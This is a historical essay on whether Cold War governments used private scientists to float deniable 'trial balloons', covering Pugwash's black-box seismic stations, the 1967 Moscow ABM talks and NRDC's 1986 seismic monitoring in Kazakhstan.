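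Somebody in Moscow may also have approved the idea in advance. One of the Soviet participants in Cambridge, the geophysicist Y. V. Riznichenko, had presented his government's seismic research programme at official talks in 1960. Brennan found that his Soviet colleagues could not agree to a freely distributed Russian edition of a joint arms control journal, apparently because officials at home would not allow it. People under such control would probably have wanted permission before endorsing monitoring stations on Soviet soil. Prior approval would also explain why someone told Kennedy the idea was a Soviet proposal. However, the statement committed nobody to a number of stations or to their locations, and the Soviet scientists may have thought it harmless enough to sign without permission and explain afterwards.

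On this evidence, the black box was most likely an expert proposal that governments took up, not a trial balloon. It certainly meets the third condition, since leaders on both sides heard the reaction. It does not meet the first, and Penney's job makes even the second doubtful.

Khrushchev probably hadn't planted the idea, but it still gave him some of the advantages of a trial balloon. He could make a concession on foreign monitoring without seeming to yield to Washington, because British scientists had suggested it and American scientists had approved it. He could also see beforehand that some prominent Americans liked it. But he read too much into their approval, and Kennedy had to tell him that the American signers spoke "as individuals" and that none was a seismologist. Their agreement meant only that the matter justified further study.

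Other private scientists had approached Khrushchev more directly. In December 1961 the American chemist Linus Pauling, then in Moscow, wrote him a letter, since published by Oregon State University, suggesting that he invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet ones. Pauling made the suggestion in his own name to the one man who could accept it, and did not need a conference or an official's backing to do so.

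### Two to four, or eight to ten

On August 15, 1962, Dean, Wiesner and a third American official met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in Dean's hotel room in Geneva for a "completely informal exchange". According to the U.S. State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, they left the meeting sure there was "no misunderstanding of position in either direction". By the following winter the two governments disagreed completely about what Dean had told Kuznetsov.

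Wiesner had noticed that Soviet earthquakes happened mostly in a few remote areas, far from most of the missile bases. He was considering a compromise that would give foreign inspectors a right to visit those areas but let them go elsewhere only if the Soviets invited them. On September 29 he told Bohlen that he had already talked to a Russian in Geneva about where the earthquakes were. The Russian had objected that Soviet intelligence installations stood in these areas, along the borders. Wiesner then asked the president whether proposing such a division would cause political trouble at home, and Kennedy seemed willing to try it if it had a chance.

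This comes close to what an official would want from a trial balloon. Wiesner raised part of an idea informally, heard an objection, and took it to the president before anyone made a formal proposal. But he held office and spoke for himself, so he was both sender and carrier. In the terms used earlier, he was sounding out the other side officially.

Dean met Kuznetsov in New York on October 30 and November 7. He gave his account in a letter of February 23, 1963, which the State Department transmitted as Dean (1963), *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He wrote it because Kuznetsov had claimed in Geneva that Dean had accepted three automatic stations and three inspections. Dean denied this, saying that when Kuznetsov asked at the October meeting whether the Americans could accept two or three of each, he had answered "emphatically no".

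In November Kuznetsov reminded Dean of Dean's earlier mention of a "small" number of inspections. Dean had avoided giving figures until Moscow accepted inspection in principle, but now, he wrote, "I decided the time had come to be specific". He said the number would be nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. He argued that with two or three visits a year the inspectors would really have only one, because they would always need to keep some in reserve. Kuznetsov said his government would never agree to anything like eight or ten. Dean also suggested dividing Soviet territory into earthquake zones and quiet zones, much as Wiesner had proposed to Kennedy.

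Dean was much less receptive to the black box than Kennedy had been. He told Kuznetsov that he had no instructions about automatic stations and was sceptical of the Pugwash reports. A month earlier, Kennedy had praised the suggestion to Khrushchev in writing. Bohlen had remarked in September that very few people at the State Department knew of the secret correspondence, and Dean may not have known of it. If so, Moscow received two different official American reactions to the same idea because Dean was unaware of the president's.

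On December 19 Khrushchev told Kennedy he understood Dean to have said that the United States might accept two to four inspections a year. Khrushchev must therefore have thought that his offer of two or three met American terms, or at least wanted Kennedy to see it that way. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. He said this was already a large reduction from a range of 12 to 20, and that he had hoped Moscow would move as far in return.

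William Foster, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the official American account in Geneva on March 1. According to his statement, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva*, Dean spoke of a small number of inspections on October 30 without giving a figure, and on November 7 he gave a range of eight to ten. Afterwards the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev asked Dean's colleague Alexander Akalovsky to confirm what Dean had said, and repeated the figure of eight to ten himself. Foster allowed that "some misunderstanding" was possible and regretted it if so, although Dean's letter had insisted that there could not be any.

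The two American accounts also differ on the Soviet position. According to Dean's letter, Kuznetsov was already talking in October about two or three inspections by invitation, and in November he read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same limits. According to Foster's statement, the Soviet position at both meetings excluded inspection altogether. Dean found the memorandum so hedged that he couldn't tell whether inspectors would have a real right to visit, which may explain part of the difference.

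If Dean remembered correctly, Moscow had named its own figure before December and did not get it from him. Its 1960 offer of three inspections fits that account. If Foster's version is right, Moscow dropped its opposition to inspection within six weeks, perhaps partly because it believed the Americans would settle for a very small number.

Kuznetsov could easily have made a sincere mistake on October 30, because he heard the word "small", and for his government a small number of inspections had always meant about three. It is harder to explain why the mistake persisted after the November meeting, when Timerbaev had checked the figure. Khrushchev may have preferred the earlier report because it was more welcome, or assumed that eight to ten was an opening bid and two to four was the real limit. He may also have known that Dean had made no such offer. Attributing the number to the Americans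 made an old Soviet offer look like a new concession and made Washington appear to have gone back on its word.

Wiesner may also have contributed to Khrushchev's belief. Jacobson and Stein mention conversations between him and the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov around this time, but what he said about inspection numbers is uncertain. Dean's letter and Foster's statement deal only with Dean, so even if both are accurate, Khrushchev may still have had an American source.

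The evidence for Dean's part is fairly good. A named participant described the conversations less than four months later, and his superiors confirmed the figure of eight to ten. But they were all defending themselves against a Soviet accusation, and Soviet notes of the October meeting would be a better test than another American denial. Neither man's remarks meet the second condition for a trial balloon, because both were senior officials talking directly to the other side. Dean's remarks were informal official hints, and by November they were close to an offer.

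There was a similar misunderstanding in the secret channel. In September Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had spoken to the Soviet ambassador about a temporary halt to underground tests. The president believed his brother had mentioned six months. In his letter, Khrushchev welcomed an apparent American agreement in principle and proposed five years. "We had never agreed to that, at all", Bohlen said when Kennedy read him the letter.

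An unofficial messenger might not have avoided this kind of trouble. Supporters of deniable proposals could argue that Khrushchev would have paid less attention to a professor's remark about a "small number" than to Dean's, but he had treated the approval of American professors at Pugwash as the agreement of the United States, even though no officials were part of that conversation.

### The treaty that needed neither

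By January the gap over inspections looked narrow. Foster said that the Soviets were at two, three or four and the Americans at ten, nine or eight, and that they might agree on some unknown number "x". Tsarapkin answered that his side had no "x". He said the Soviet Union opposed even one inspection in principle and had offered its figure as a basis for agreement, not for bargaining. He wanted to settle the numbers before discussing procedures, but Foster wanted to know first what the inspectors would be allowed to do, because a quota would be useless if they could not carry out the visits.

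In the spring, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the difference between his three inspections and their seven "should not be impossible to resolve". Their message, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, called the gap over automatic stations "fairly narrow". Burr and Montford say that Kennedy would have considered six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on arrangements. Khrushchev did not change his position, and complained to the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted inspection were working for governments trying to send spies into his country. Some American observers thought their own government was too strict. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the U.S. insistence on inspections appear unwarranted.

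The three governments reached a treaty by dropping the question of inspections. In June 1963 Kennedy called for a new effort in a speech that Khrushchev praised, and negotiators met in Moscow the following month. On August 5 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests and did not provide for black boxes or inspectors.

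The United States and Britain had offered much the same bargain on August 27, 1962, while the first of that summer's Pugwash conferences was still meeting. Jacobson and Stein write that the Soviet Union rejected the draft because it would "legalize" underground tests. By the following summer, Khrushchev was willing to accept a treaty that allowed them. Burr and Montford connect the change with the fright of the missile crisis, Soviet hostility to China and the better atmosphere after Kennedy's speech.

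The black box's appearance at Pugwash a year earlier cannot explain this treaty, because the box was a way to police underground tests, which the treaty permits. British Pugwash tells the story of the box right after saying that the conferences are widely credited with laying the treaty's foundations. The conferences may have helped in other ways, for instance by accustoming scientists from both sides to discussing monitoring. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Wiesner recalled that Kennedy was very disappointed not to get a complete ban. Underground testing became routine, and Soviet territory had no foreign seismic stations of the kind Khrushchev had offered until private American scientists brought some in the 1980s.

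## Missile defence talks between American and Soviet scientists, 1964–72

Pugwash can claim more credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 than for the test ban. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two such defences each, one around the capital and one around a field of the country's own missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each, and the treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. American scientists had urged such limits on their Soviet colleagues since 1964.

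One of the scientists' meetings, held in Moscow in December 1967, is unusually well documented. A member of the American group wrote down what officials in Washington had told them beforehand, and the group kept a detailed record of what people said in Moscow. Comparing the two is about the best available way to check whether officials sent ideas with the scientists.

### How a defence could provoke an attack

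Most Soviet participants thought it perverse to limit missile defences. Mikhail Millionshchikov, an engineer who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, recalled hearing the American engineer Jack Ruina propose a ban on them in 1964. He said the Soviet side had not thought the idea worth analysing. Memories of the Second World War were too vivid, and a ban on defences alone was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves". His colleague Aleksandr Shchukin argued that improving one's defences was perfectly moral, however many weapons each side had.

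The Americans replied that a defence makes the other side build more missiles. As an illustration, suppose the United States wants to be sure that 200 warheads would reach the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union installs 100 interceptors that would stop about 30 of them. American planners can't know how well the interceptors work, so they assume each will stop a warhead, and they add 100 warheads to the original 200. In a war, about 270 would get through instead of 200. The Soviet Union would have paid for a defence and made itself less safe.

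Defences could also tempt a government to strike first. If the Soviet Union attacked without warning and destroyed 150 of 200 American missiles, the other 50 could still devastate its cities. But with 100 interceptors, the Soviet Union could fire two at each of the 50 and hope to stop most of them. The same interceptors would be of little use against all 200. In a crisis, each government would know this and might attack because it feared the other was about to.

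American war planners responded to the Soviet defences around Moscow by aiming more weapons at them. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes General Lee Butler, who took over the American strategic bomber and missile command in 1991 and learned that the plan was to hit the edge of Moscow with scores of warheads. A command history covering the first half of 1968 had already described such planning.

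### Official proposals in 1964

American officials had proposed limits on missile defences before the scientists made much progress on the idea. On January 16, 1964, William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, which Nazarkin (2021) quotes, Foster argued that both countries could give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) believes this was the first such approach, and says Moscow heard of others made to Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister.

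The same month, the United States formally proposed a verified freeze on strategic weapons, including anti-missile missiles, at the official eighteen-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. The journalist John Maddox described the Soviet response as lukewarm in the July 1964 newsletter of Pugwash (1964). Pugwash met at the end of January in Udaipur, India, where the Americans pressed their Soviet colleagues about missile defences.

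The American scientists at Udaipur were therefore not raising an idea their government was afraid to raise. If the Soviet participants had reacted furiously, officials in Washington would not have needed to disown the idea and could not have done so convincingly.

A smaller forum, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, grew out of these contacts. Its organisers began work in 1961, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to its papers, *RG XXI-B*. Donald Brennan, who had passed the sketch of a weapons lock to Artsimovich, chaired the effort in 1962. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, took over in 1963 with money from the Ford Foundation. The group first met near Boston in June 1964. Millionshchikov led five Soviet participants, and the Americans included Henry Kissinger, Ruina and Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser. Pugwash reported that the chairmen thought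 the two sides now understood each other much better on a number of issues, but it did not name the issues. Contact then fell off, and in 1967 Doty said he regretted how little there had been over the previous three years.

Officials kept trying in the meantime. In June 1967 President Johnson had Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, make the case against ABMs to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Dobrynin later told the American ambassador that the large audience had inhibited McNamara, and that a diplomat could hardly hold his own on this subject because opponents of an agreement would raise technical objections he could not answer. A Soviet physicist could answer them, so Americans who wanted an agreement had a good reason to talk to Soviet scientists that had nothing to do with deniability.

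### Clearance and briefing

In October 1967 Doty wrote to McNamara that the Soviet scientists had invited his group to Moscow for December 28–30 (Doty 1967). He had heard that Kosygin had cleared the idea, and that official talks probably couldn't begin before the 1968 American presidential election but private technical talks among scientists could start at once. Doty wasn't sure how well connected his Soviet contacts were to decision-makers. He told McNamara that the group had always kept Washington informed and had benefited from its briefings, and asked how to keep future contacts free of anything contrary to American interests.

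If Doty's contacts were right, Kosygin cleared a meeting and its general subject. That does not show that he approved any idea a Soviet scientist would raise there. The same is true of McNamara, whom Doty was asking for guidance rather than a proposal to carry.

The group received its guidance on December 5. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), written by a member two weeks later, describes a discussion with officials from the State Department, Foster's agency and elsewhere, followed by one with Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official. Almost everyone in the group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet Union into official talks. Kohler agreed and repeated that they should press for them. Washington had already proposed such talks and was waiting for Moscow to set a date or refuse, so here too the visitors would be urging the Soviets to accept an open offer.

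Kohler also said he would like to hear Soviet reactions to several subjects, including West Germany's approaches to eastern Europe, France's growing links with Moscow, trouble on the Korean border, China, and a Common Market with Britain in it. These were all events or trends rather than ideas that Moscow could accept or turn down. He was using the group to gather information, as officials commonly do when their acquaintances travel.

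He preferred that the visitors have no formal link with the American embassy, and told them to find an interpreter elsewhere. A government might give this advice so that it could disown the visitors, or just so that the Soviet scientists would take them for independent experts.

The group also asked whether it could deliver the results of American seismic research near the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet Far East. Kohler thought this was a poor idea. He said the data should go through official channels first, and agreed to try to have them delivered before the trip so that the scientists could mention the delivery and ask for more exchanges.

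That is good evidence about one kind of errand but weaker evidence about trial balloons, since a government has little reason to deny a set of earthquake readings. The notes also cover only what officials said to the whole group. Someone could have spoken privately to one traveller, such as Kissinger, who was a White House consultant.

### The back row

The meeting took place at the House of Scientists in Moscow. According to the confidential record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), seven Americans attended: Doty, Wiesner, Ruina, Kissinger, the chemist Franklin Long, the weapons analyst George Rathjens and Benjamin Brown, the group's secretary. The ten Soviet participants included Millionshchikov, the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Pyotr Kapitsa, the historian Vladimir Khvostov and Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Academy of Sciences' institute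 on the United States.

A correction slip in the record identifies Shchukin as an academician from an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad. According to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, he was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production. The Americans may not have known this when they wrote the slip.

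Nine more Soviet men came and went, sat in the back row and said nothing. The National Security Archive has identified most of them. Anatoly Gryzlov was a colonel general on the General Staff who handled disarmament questions between the defence and foreign ministries. V. M. Karetnikov was a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, Mikhail Shelepin worked for the Foreign Ministry, and Stepan Korneev, nominally of the Academy of Sciences, was a KGB colonel. The Archive believes another, Sokolov, was the first deputy defence minister, but the surname is very common, so this could be a mistake.

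Because these men attended, the meeting was Track 1.5 on the Soviet side, whatever anyone called it. Soviet officials could see how the Americans reacted without relying on a report from Millionshchikov. But a Soviet physicist who had come to agree with the Americans about missile defence would have had to say so in front of the General Staff.

The two sides had drawn up different agendas. The American one covered new technologies that upset the strategic balance, why each side overreacts to the other, what limits they might agree on, and how far they could verify these without inspectors. Millionshchikov opened by accepting it, then read out his own. His began with the strategic situation and ways of cutting nuclear weapons to a "minimum umbrella", reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". It then moved to the Vietnam war, the planned treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and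 relations between the two countries. The Americans went along with this, though their secretary noted that it differed substantially from their proposal. The two sides spent the whole second session and part of the third on Vietnam.

### Talking points from Washington

Doty told the Soviet scientists at the start that the group's opinions on the strategic balance were close to the Johnson administration's, and that it had good contacts in government. But he said its members would speak as individuals, and would distinguish their own views from the administration's and from American opinion when necessary. A listener would have concluded that the group probably knew what Washington would accept, but could not commit it to anything.

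Much of what the Americans then said matches the notes of December 5.

| Discussed in Washington | Said or written in Moscow |
|---|---|
| Press for official talks | Wiesner suggested that both sides tell their governments that talks were important and urgent. Doty hoped they could start before McNamara left office. |
| Explain missiles with several warheads as a response to Soviet defences | Ruina called them essentially a way of getting through defences. Rathjens said they were the American response to ABMs. |
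| Find out what the Tallinn system, a Soviet network of defensive missiles, was for | Rathjens asked whether it was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both. |
| Say that Soviet orbital missiles look like first-strike weapons, perhaps aimed at airfields | Rathjens said that they seemed designed to strike American air bases. |
| Look for limits that need no formal inspection agreement | Doty asked how far the two sides could go with each doing its own checking. |
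| Stop using the word "freeze" | The American discussion paper listed a "freeze" on offensive weapons among the options. |

The officials' points evidently reached Moscow, but the scientists probably needed little persuading to make them, apart from the word "freeze". Wiesner and Ruina had advised their own government against ABMs, and in *Look* magazine Wiesner had attacked its decision to deploy them. The points were also explanations and questions rather than proposals. Washington could learn something about Soviet defences from a Soviet answer about the Tallinn system, but nothing about how Moscow would receive an American proposal.

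When Wiesner described the deterrent he had once imagined, with 100 or 200 rockets on each side, Kapitsa interrupted to ask whether the United States would really agree to such cuts, since it had refused to sign the convention banning chemical weapons. Wiesner answered that nobody could inspect for chemical and biological weapons, and that inspection was the key. This explained the earlier refusal, but Wiesner did not say whether the United States would agree to the cuts, and as an unofficial visitor he could not have answered that question.

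### Candidates for a trial balloon

Doty came fairly close to testing a proposal on the last day. He said the United States had about 2,200 delivery vehicles for nuclear weapons and had described its planned light defence in detail. If it kept both at that level, apart from maintenance and improvements, he asked, was there a level at which the Soviet Union would also stop, and could his colleagues imagine a date? Millionshchikov said he preferred to look at the matter more generally, and talked about confidence and Vietnam. The notes of December 5 contain no such question, and Doty most likely thought of it himself, although an official who wanted to know the answer might have asked him to put it in just this way.

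That afternoon he suggested that the simplest arrangement might be a small defence on each side, with the same number of interceptors and radars. Kapitsa proposed calling it a "mini-system". The group also discussed whether defences of missile sites should count separately from defences of cities. The 1972 treaty was similar, in that it gave both countries equal limits and distinguished a capital from a missile field. But there are few ways to limit a defence, and equal numbers is the most obvious one, so the two governments could easily have arrived at it without help during two and a half years of negotiations.

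Moscow had not yet agreed to official talks when Millionshchikov put the question of how to keep ABMs thin on an unofficial agenda. Wiesner asked whether he really wanted to discuss it, and Millionshchikov said yes. If someone in the Soviet government wondered whether limits on ABMs might be acceptable after all, he could have let Millionshchikov raise the subject and sent Gryzlov to listen.

He had almost nothing to say about it, however, explaining that "our information is also too thin" for details. He later objected that all systems were in a sense thin. Artsimovich said that the Soviet side did not distinguish between thin and thick defences, and that those who had introduced the distinction should perhaps have thought about it. The Americans had introduced it to describe their own planned defence against China. Shchukin said that a defence too weak to affect the balance would be a cobweb.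 If officials had approved an idea for testing, they had not told the scientists presenting it what it was.

The best candidate for a deniable trial balloon came from Kissinger and concerned Vietnam. Arbatov asked him what an end to the American bombing might look like. Kissinger said he could not give an authoritative answer and would speak only "in an illustrative way". He suggested that an intermediary trusted by both sides could say he understood that negotiations would follow a halt and that North Vietnam would not send men south at a greater rate. Washington could meanwhile tell the intermediary privately that the halt was unconditional, and both sides would save face.

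This was a specific and delicate proposal from Kissinger, who advised the White House and could be disowned as a Harvard professor. Millionshchikov replied that finding an intermediary was not the main point and that the United States first had to stop its aggression. However, the notes of the Washington briefing do not mention Vietnam, and nothing in the Moscow record indicates that anyone had approved the formula, which Kissinger was quite capable of inventing on the spot.

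### What each side would take home

The Americans clearly meant to report to their government. Doty said the most useful message they could take back was a Soviet answer on what would be possible after Vietnam. He also promised to deliver two points about the war that Millionshchikov wanted both groups to pass on. Long was less hopeful about the effect. When he had offered his views on Vietnam to acquaintances in Washington, they had said they would be glad to have them, but that his views were well known and unlikely to get far unless he had something new to add.

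Millionshchikov thought it premature to take the questions about missiles to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. At the end he repeated that the discussion had been purely academic and that they were not ready to send these matters to the governmental level. Although government officials were sitting behind him, his description of an examination is plausible, and it suggests that a Soviet scientist who took an idea to the leadership had to understand it well enough to defend it. The meeting produced a list of eleven questions for further study.

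Another Soviet participant, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, said that despite earlier reports home, governments had not put a single Pugwash proposal into effect.

### How the argument may have reached Soviet leaders

Four and a half years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty based on the idea it had not thought worth analysing. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, gives Artsimovich and Millionshchikov part of the credit. By his account, American scientists proposed in 1964 a treaty to limit ABMs, and the two men later helped persuade their government. He says such discussions sometimes served as an informal "backchannel" through which governments could consider possible arms control initiatives. This resembles the claim about trial balloons, except that in his example the American scientists make the proposal and no official sends it.

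The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after several informal meetings. Two American scientists who met him before and after confirmed the change. Soviet Pugwash participants also had access to power, because some knew members of the leadership and others worked under scientists whom the leaders respected. At a conference in 1967, a Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. By the time of the negotiations, Soviet officials were themselves saying that missile defences could upset the balance.

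The weak point in Evangelista's account is how little direct evidence he has that any of the scientists put the argument to Kosygin or to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. He infers it from the scientists' access to the leaders, the timing and the words that officials later used. Soviet officials may have adopted those words simply because the American negotiators understood them.

The Moscow record gives Evangelista's argument little support. Three years after his supposed conversion, Millionshchikov said he was satisfied that his American colleagues had shifted their views and were now willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Khvostov and Shchukin said much the same. Shchukin and the aerospace engineer Anatoly Blagonravov still denied that defences drove improvements in offensive missiles. Artsimovich barely spoke about missiles. But generals were listening, so Millionshchikov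 had good reason to present any agreement as an American concession.

But the Americans had changed their position by the time they wrote their discussion paper. In it they acknowledged that they had previously proposed banning defences and that the Soviet side had preferred to limit offensive missiles and defences together, and they wrote that "we agree that this is the practical problem". In 1972 the governments limited both, signing an interim agreement on offensive missiles alongside the ABM Treaty. The claim that Soviet scientists persuaded the Americans could therefore fit the sequence of events about as well. It would also have the same flaw, because Wiesner told the meeting that officials had already discussed talks covering both kinds of weapon.

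Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. A nationwide defence would have been very expensive, and Kohler told the American group that Kosygin was conscious of costs. Soviet advisers had probably concluded that their interceptors didn't work well, though this is hard to establish. If so, the leaders were giving up little. The treaty also let them keep the defence around Moscow. Finally, they wanted better relations with Washington and an agreement as evidence of the improvement.

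They had also heard the argument from American officials since Foster's lunch. According to the Office of the Historian, the two governments were about to announce formal talks in August 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks opened in November 1969, when Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser, and American negotiators could then make the case directly. The National Security Archive notes that officials in the Nixon administration valued the treaty because it could help check the Soviet offensive threat.

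These explanations are compatible with Evangelista's. If Dobrynin was right that diplomats lost technical arguments to the military, a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement for reasons of cost or policy would have needed scientists who could tell him it was safe. Several Soviet scientists had been discussing the question with Americans for years. They probably helped, but nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed without them.

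### Persuading and testing

Even if Evangelista is right about everything, he describes persuasion, not the testing of an official idea. If someone in Washington had used the Udaipur conference to test a ban on missile defences, they would have learned by February 1964 that the answer was no. The American scientists kept arguing because they believed they were right and could change their colleagues' minds.

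There is similar confusion about a Soviet proposal of 1962. That year Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the United Nations that the two powers could keep a small number of missiles during the early stages of disarmament. This was the "umbrella" that Khvostov and Wiesner were still discussing in Moscow. Maddox wrote in the 1964 Pugwash newsletter that there was "little doubt" that "the work of the conference" had inspired the proposal. He meant the official conference in Geneva, though readers of a Pugwash publication will naturally assume he meant a Pugwash conference. About Pugwash, he said only that the ideas discussed there corresponded closely to those discussed in Geneva.

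Maddox gave no evidence for either conference beyond order and resemblance, the weakest of the grades set out earlier. The Geneva conference opened in March 1962, Pugwash met in Cambridge in August, and Gromyko spoke in September. These dates are consistent with the umbrella originating at Geneva, at Pugwash, or with a Soviet official who thought of it independently. They are also consistent with Moscow sending it to Cambridge as a trial balloon before Gromyko spoke. Like the black-box stations that Khrushchev took up the same month, the umbrella would count as a trial balloon only with a document from before the meeting.

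Maddox also called the Geneva conference a "sensitive sounding board" for telling promising proposals from the many that people could put on paper. Official delegations could evidently test ideas there under their own names. Without relying on academics to raise them, governments had proposed fairly intrusive measures, including freezes, control posts in central Europe and the destruction of old bombers, and had found out which ones interested the other side.

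The American argument about missile defence meets the first of the three conditions for a trial balloon only loosely, in that officials shared it. It fails the second because, although the scientists spoke as individuals, their government had openly made the same proposal and could not have disowned it. Soviet officials heard the reaction from the back row, and it probably reached American officials too, because Doty habitually reported to Washington. It is less clear whether the Soviet side was floating a trial balloon, because no Soviet counterpart to the notes of December 5 has come to light. Millionshchikov's instructions, if he had any, or Gryzlov's report to the General Staff could still show that the item about thin defences was more than a borrowed phrase.

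## Private verification experiments in the Soviet Union, 1986–89

The American scientists left Moscow in 1967 with a list of questions for further study. Another group of Americans installed seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1986 and measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that also campaigned against nuclear testing, organised both projects with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet government had long resisted giving American officials this sort of access, so these projects are a good place to look for evidence that a government used private citizens to try out intrusive inspection.

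### Permission after the signature

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August. The Reagan administration refused to join him, saying nobody could verify a ban because small underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes.

In September, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel met Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that Velikhov had suggested the Soviet government "might be willing" to let an outside group set up seismic monitoring. *An appreciation*, a 2025 obituary of Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, dates the conversation to October and reports that Velikhov said the government would be willing. The later version sounds more like an official message, but the earlier one is probably closer to what he said.

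Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, was working on a similar idea. Cochran recalls in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts* (2026) that he first wanted to expose secret American tests by putting seismometers around the Nevada Test Site. He thought no donor would pay for something so one-sided, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In January 1986, Cochran took a Soviet diplomat to lunch and showed him draft letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev for permission. The diplomat insisted on adding a call for Reagan to join the moratorium, which Cochran says scuttled the idea. According to von Hippel, the Soviet foreign ministry also found the proposal unacceptable.

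Another American scientist advised Cochran to try the Academy instead, and in May Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow to consider three plans. Two needed the American government's cooperation, so the third, from NRDC, won. Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement on May 28. DeWind then went to the Moscow office of The New York Times, which reported the agreement the next day.

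Cochran has given two accounts of whether Velikhov had permission to sign. In an April 1987 award speech, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, he said the Soviet government had approved the basic idea by May 28. In 2026 he said Velikhov had invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed, and never got them. Soviet documents suggest that formal approval came after the signing. Six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, sent the party leadership a memo about the project four weeks later, on June 25. The Communist Party Central Committee's resolution of July 9, 1986, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, accepted the memo and declared the government's support for the agreement.

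By then the Americans had been in Moscow for several days with what Cochran says was 20 tons of equipment. Officials at first refused to let them travel to the test area. Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that the military strongly opposed the experiment, and von Hippel and colleagues report strong opposition in the Politburo too. To get around this opposition, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum saying the project did not need to record Soviet nuclear tests. The team began setting up its first station on July 9, the date of the resolution.

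### What the stations recorded

By the end of August the two teams had three stations running about 200 kilometres from the test site. The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial explosions, American tests in Nevada and the background vibration of the ground, which determines how small an explosion a station can detect. Some of the seismologists who designed the project had calculated that 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if a cheat muffled the explosion in a large cavern. They assumed that Kazakhstan had quiet sites and rock that carried high-frequency waves well. The first data were consistent with both assumptions.

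Gorbachev ended his moratorium in February 1987. A few days before each Soviet test, a military official flew to each station, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. An official returned the day after the test to let them restart. Transport was so slow that the stations were off about half the time over the first two months. But the Soviet Union, which had never announced its tests before, was now giving an American environmental group formal advance notice of them.

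The stations could help to measure Soviet explosions that they were not allowed to record. American officials had accused Moscow of breaking the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. Their estimates of Soviet test sizes relied on the waves that reached distant seismometers. Rock under Kazakhstan weakens these waves less than rock under Nevada does, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada. Because the American government knew the size of its own tests, analysts could use a Kazakh station's recording of one to work out how much the waves had weakened along the way. Waves from Kazakhstan to Nevada weaken by the same amount, so analysts could then correct their estimates of Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran said the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

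### Washington's reaction

DeWind and Cochran visited the State Department before their first trip and briefed Paul Nitze, among others. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary, sent DeWind a short letter asking him to keep American policies in mind, which they took as permission. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from within the executive branch and includes an offer to hand the whole project over to the government.

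The Pentagon was hostile. In *Chris Paine (US nuclear politics), 1995* (Spencer 1995), Paine, a congressional aide who had joined the negotiating team, recalls telling Richard Perle, by then an assistant secretary of defence, about the project. Perle was upset to learn that American scientists were "running around the Soviet Union" without his knowledge.

When NRDC invited Soviet seismologists to choose sites in Nevada, the administration limited their visit to seven days. It said they could not see the proposed sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring a large explosion by timing its shock wave along a cable in a nearby hole. CORRTEX worked poorly below 75 kilotons, so it could help police the 150-kiloton limit but not a complete test ban. The Soviet government refused this condition, and the seismologists worked in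 California, choosing the sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

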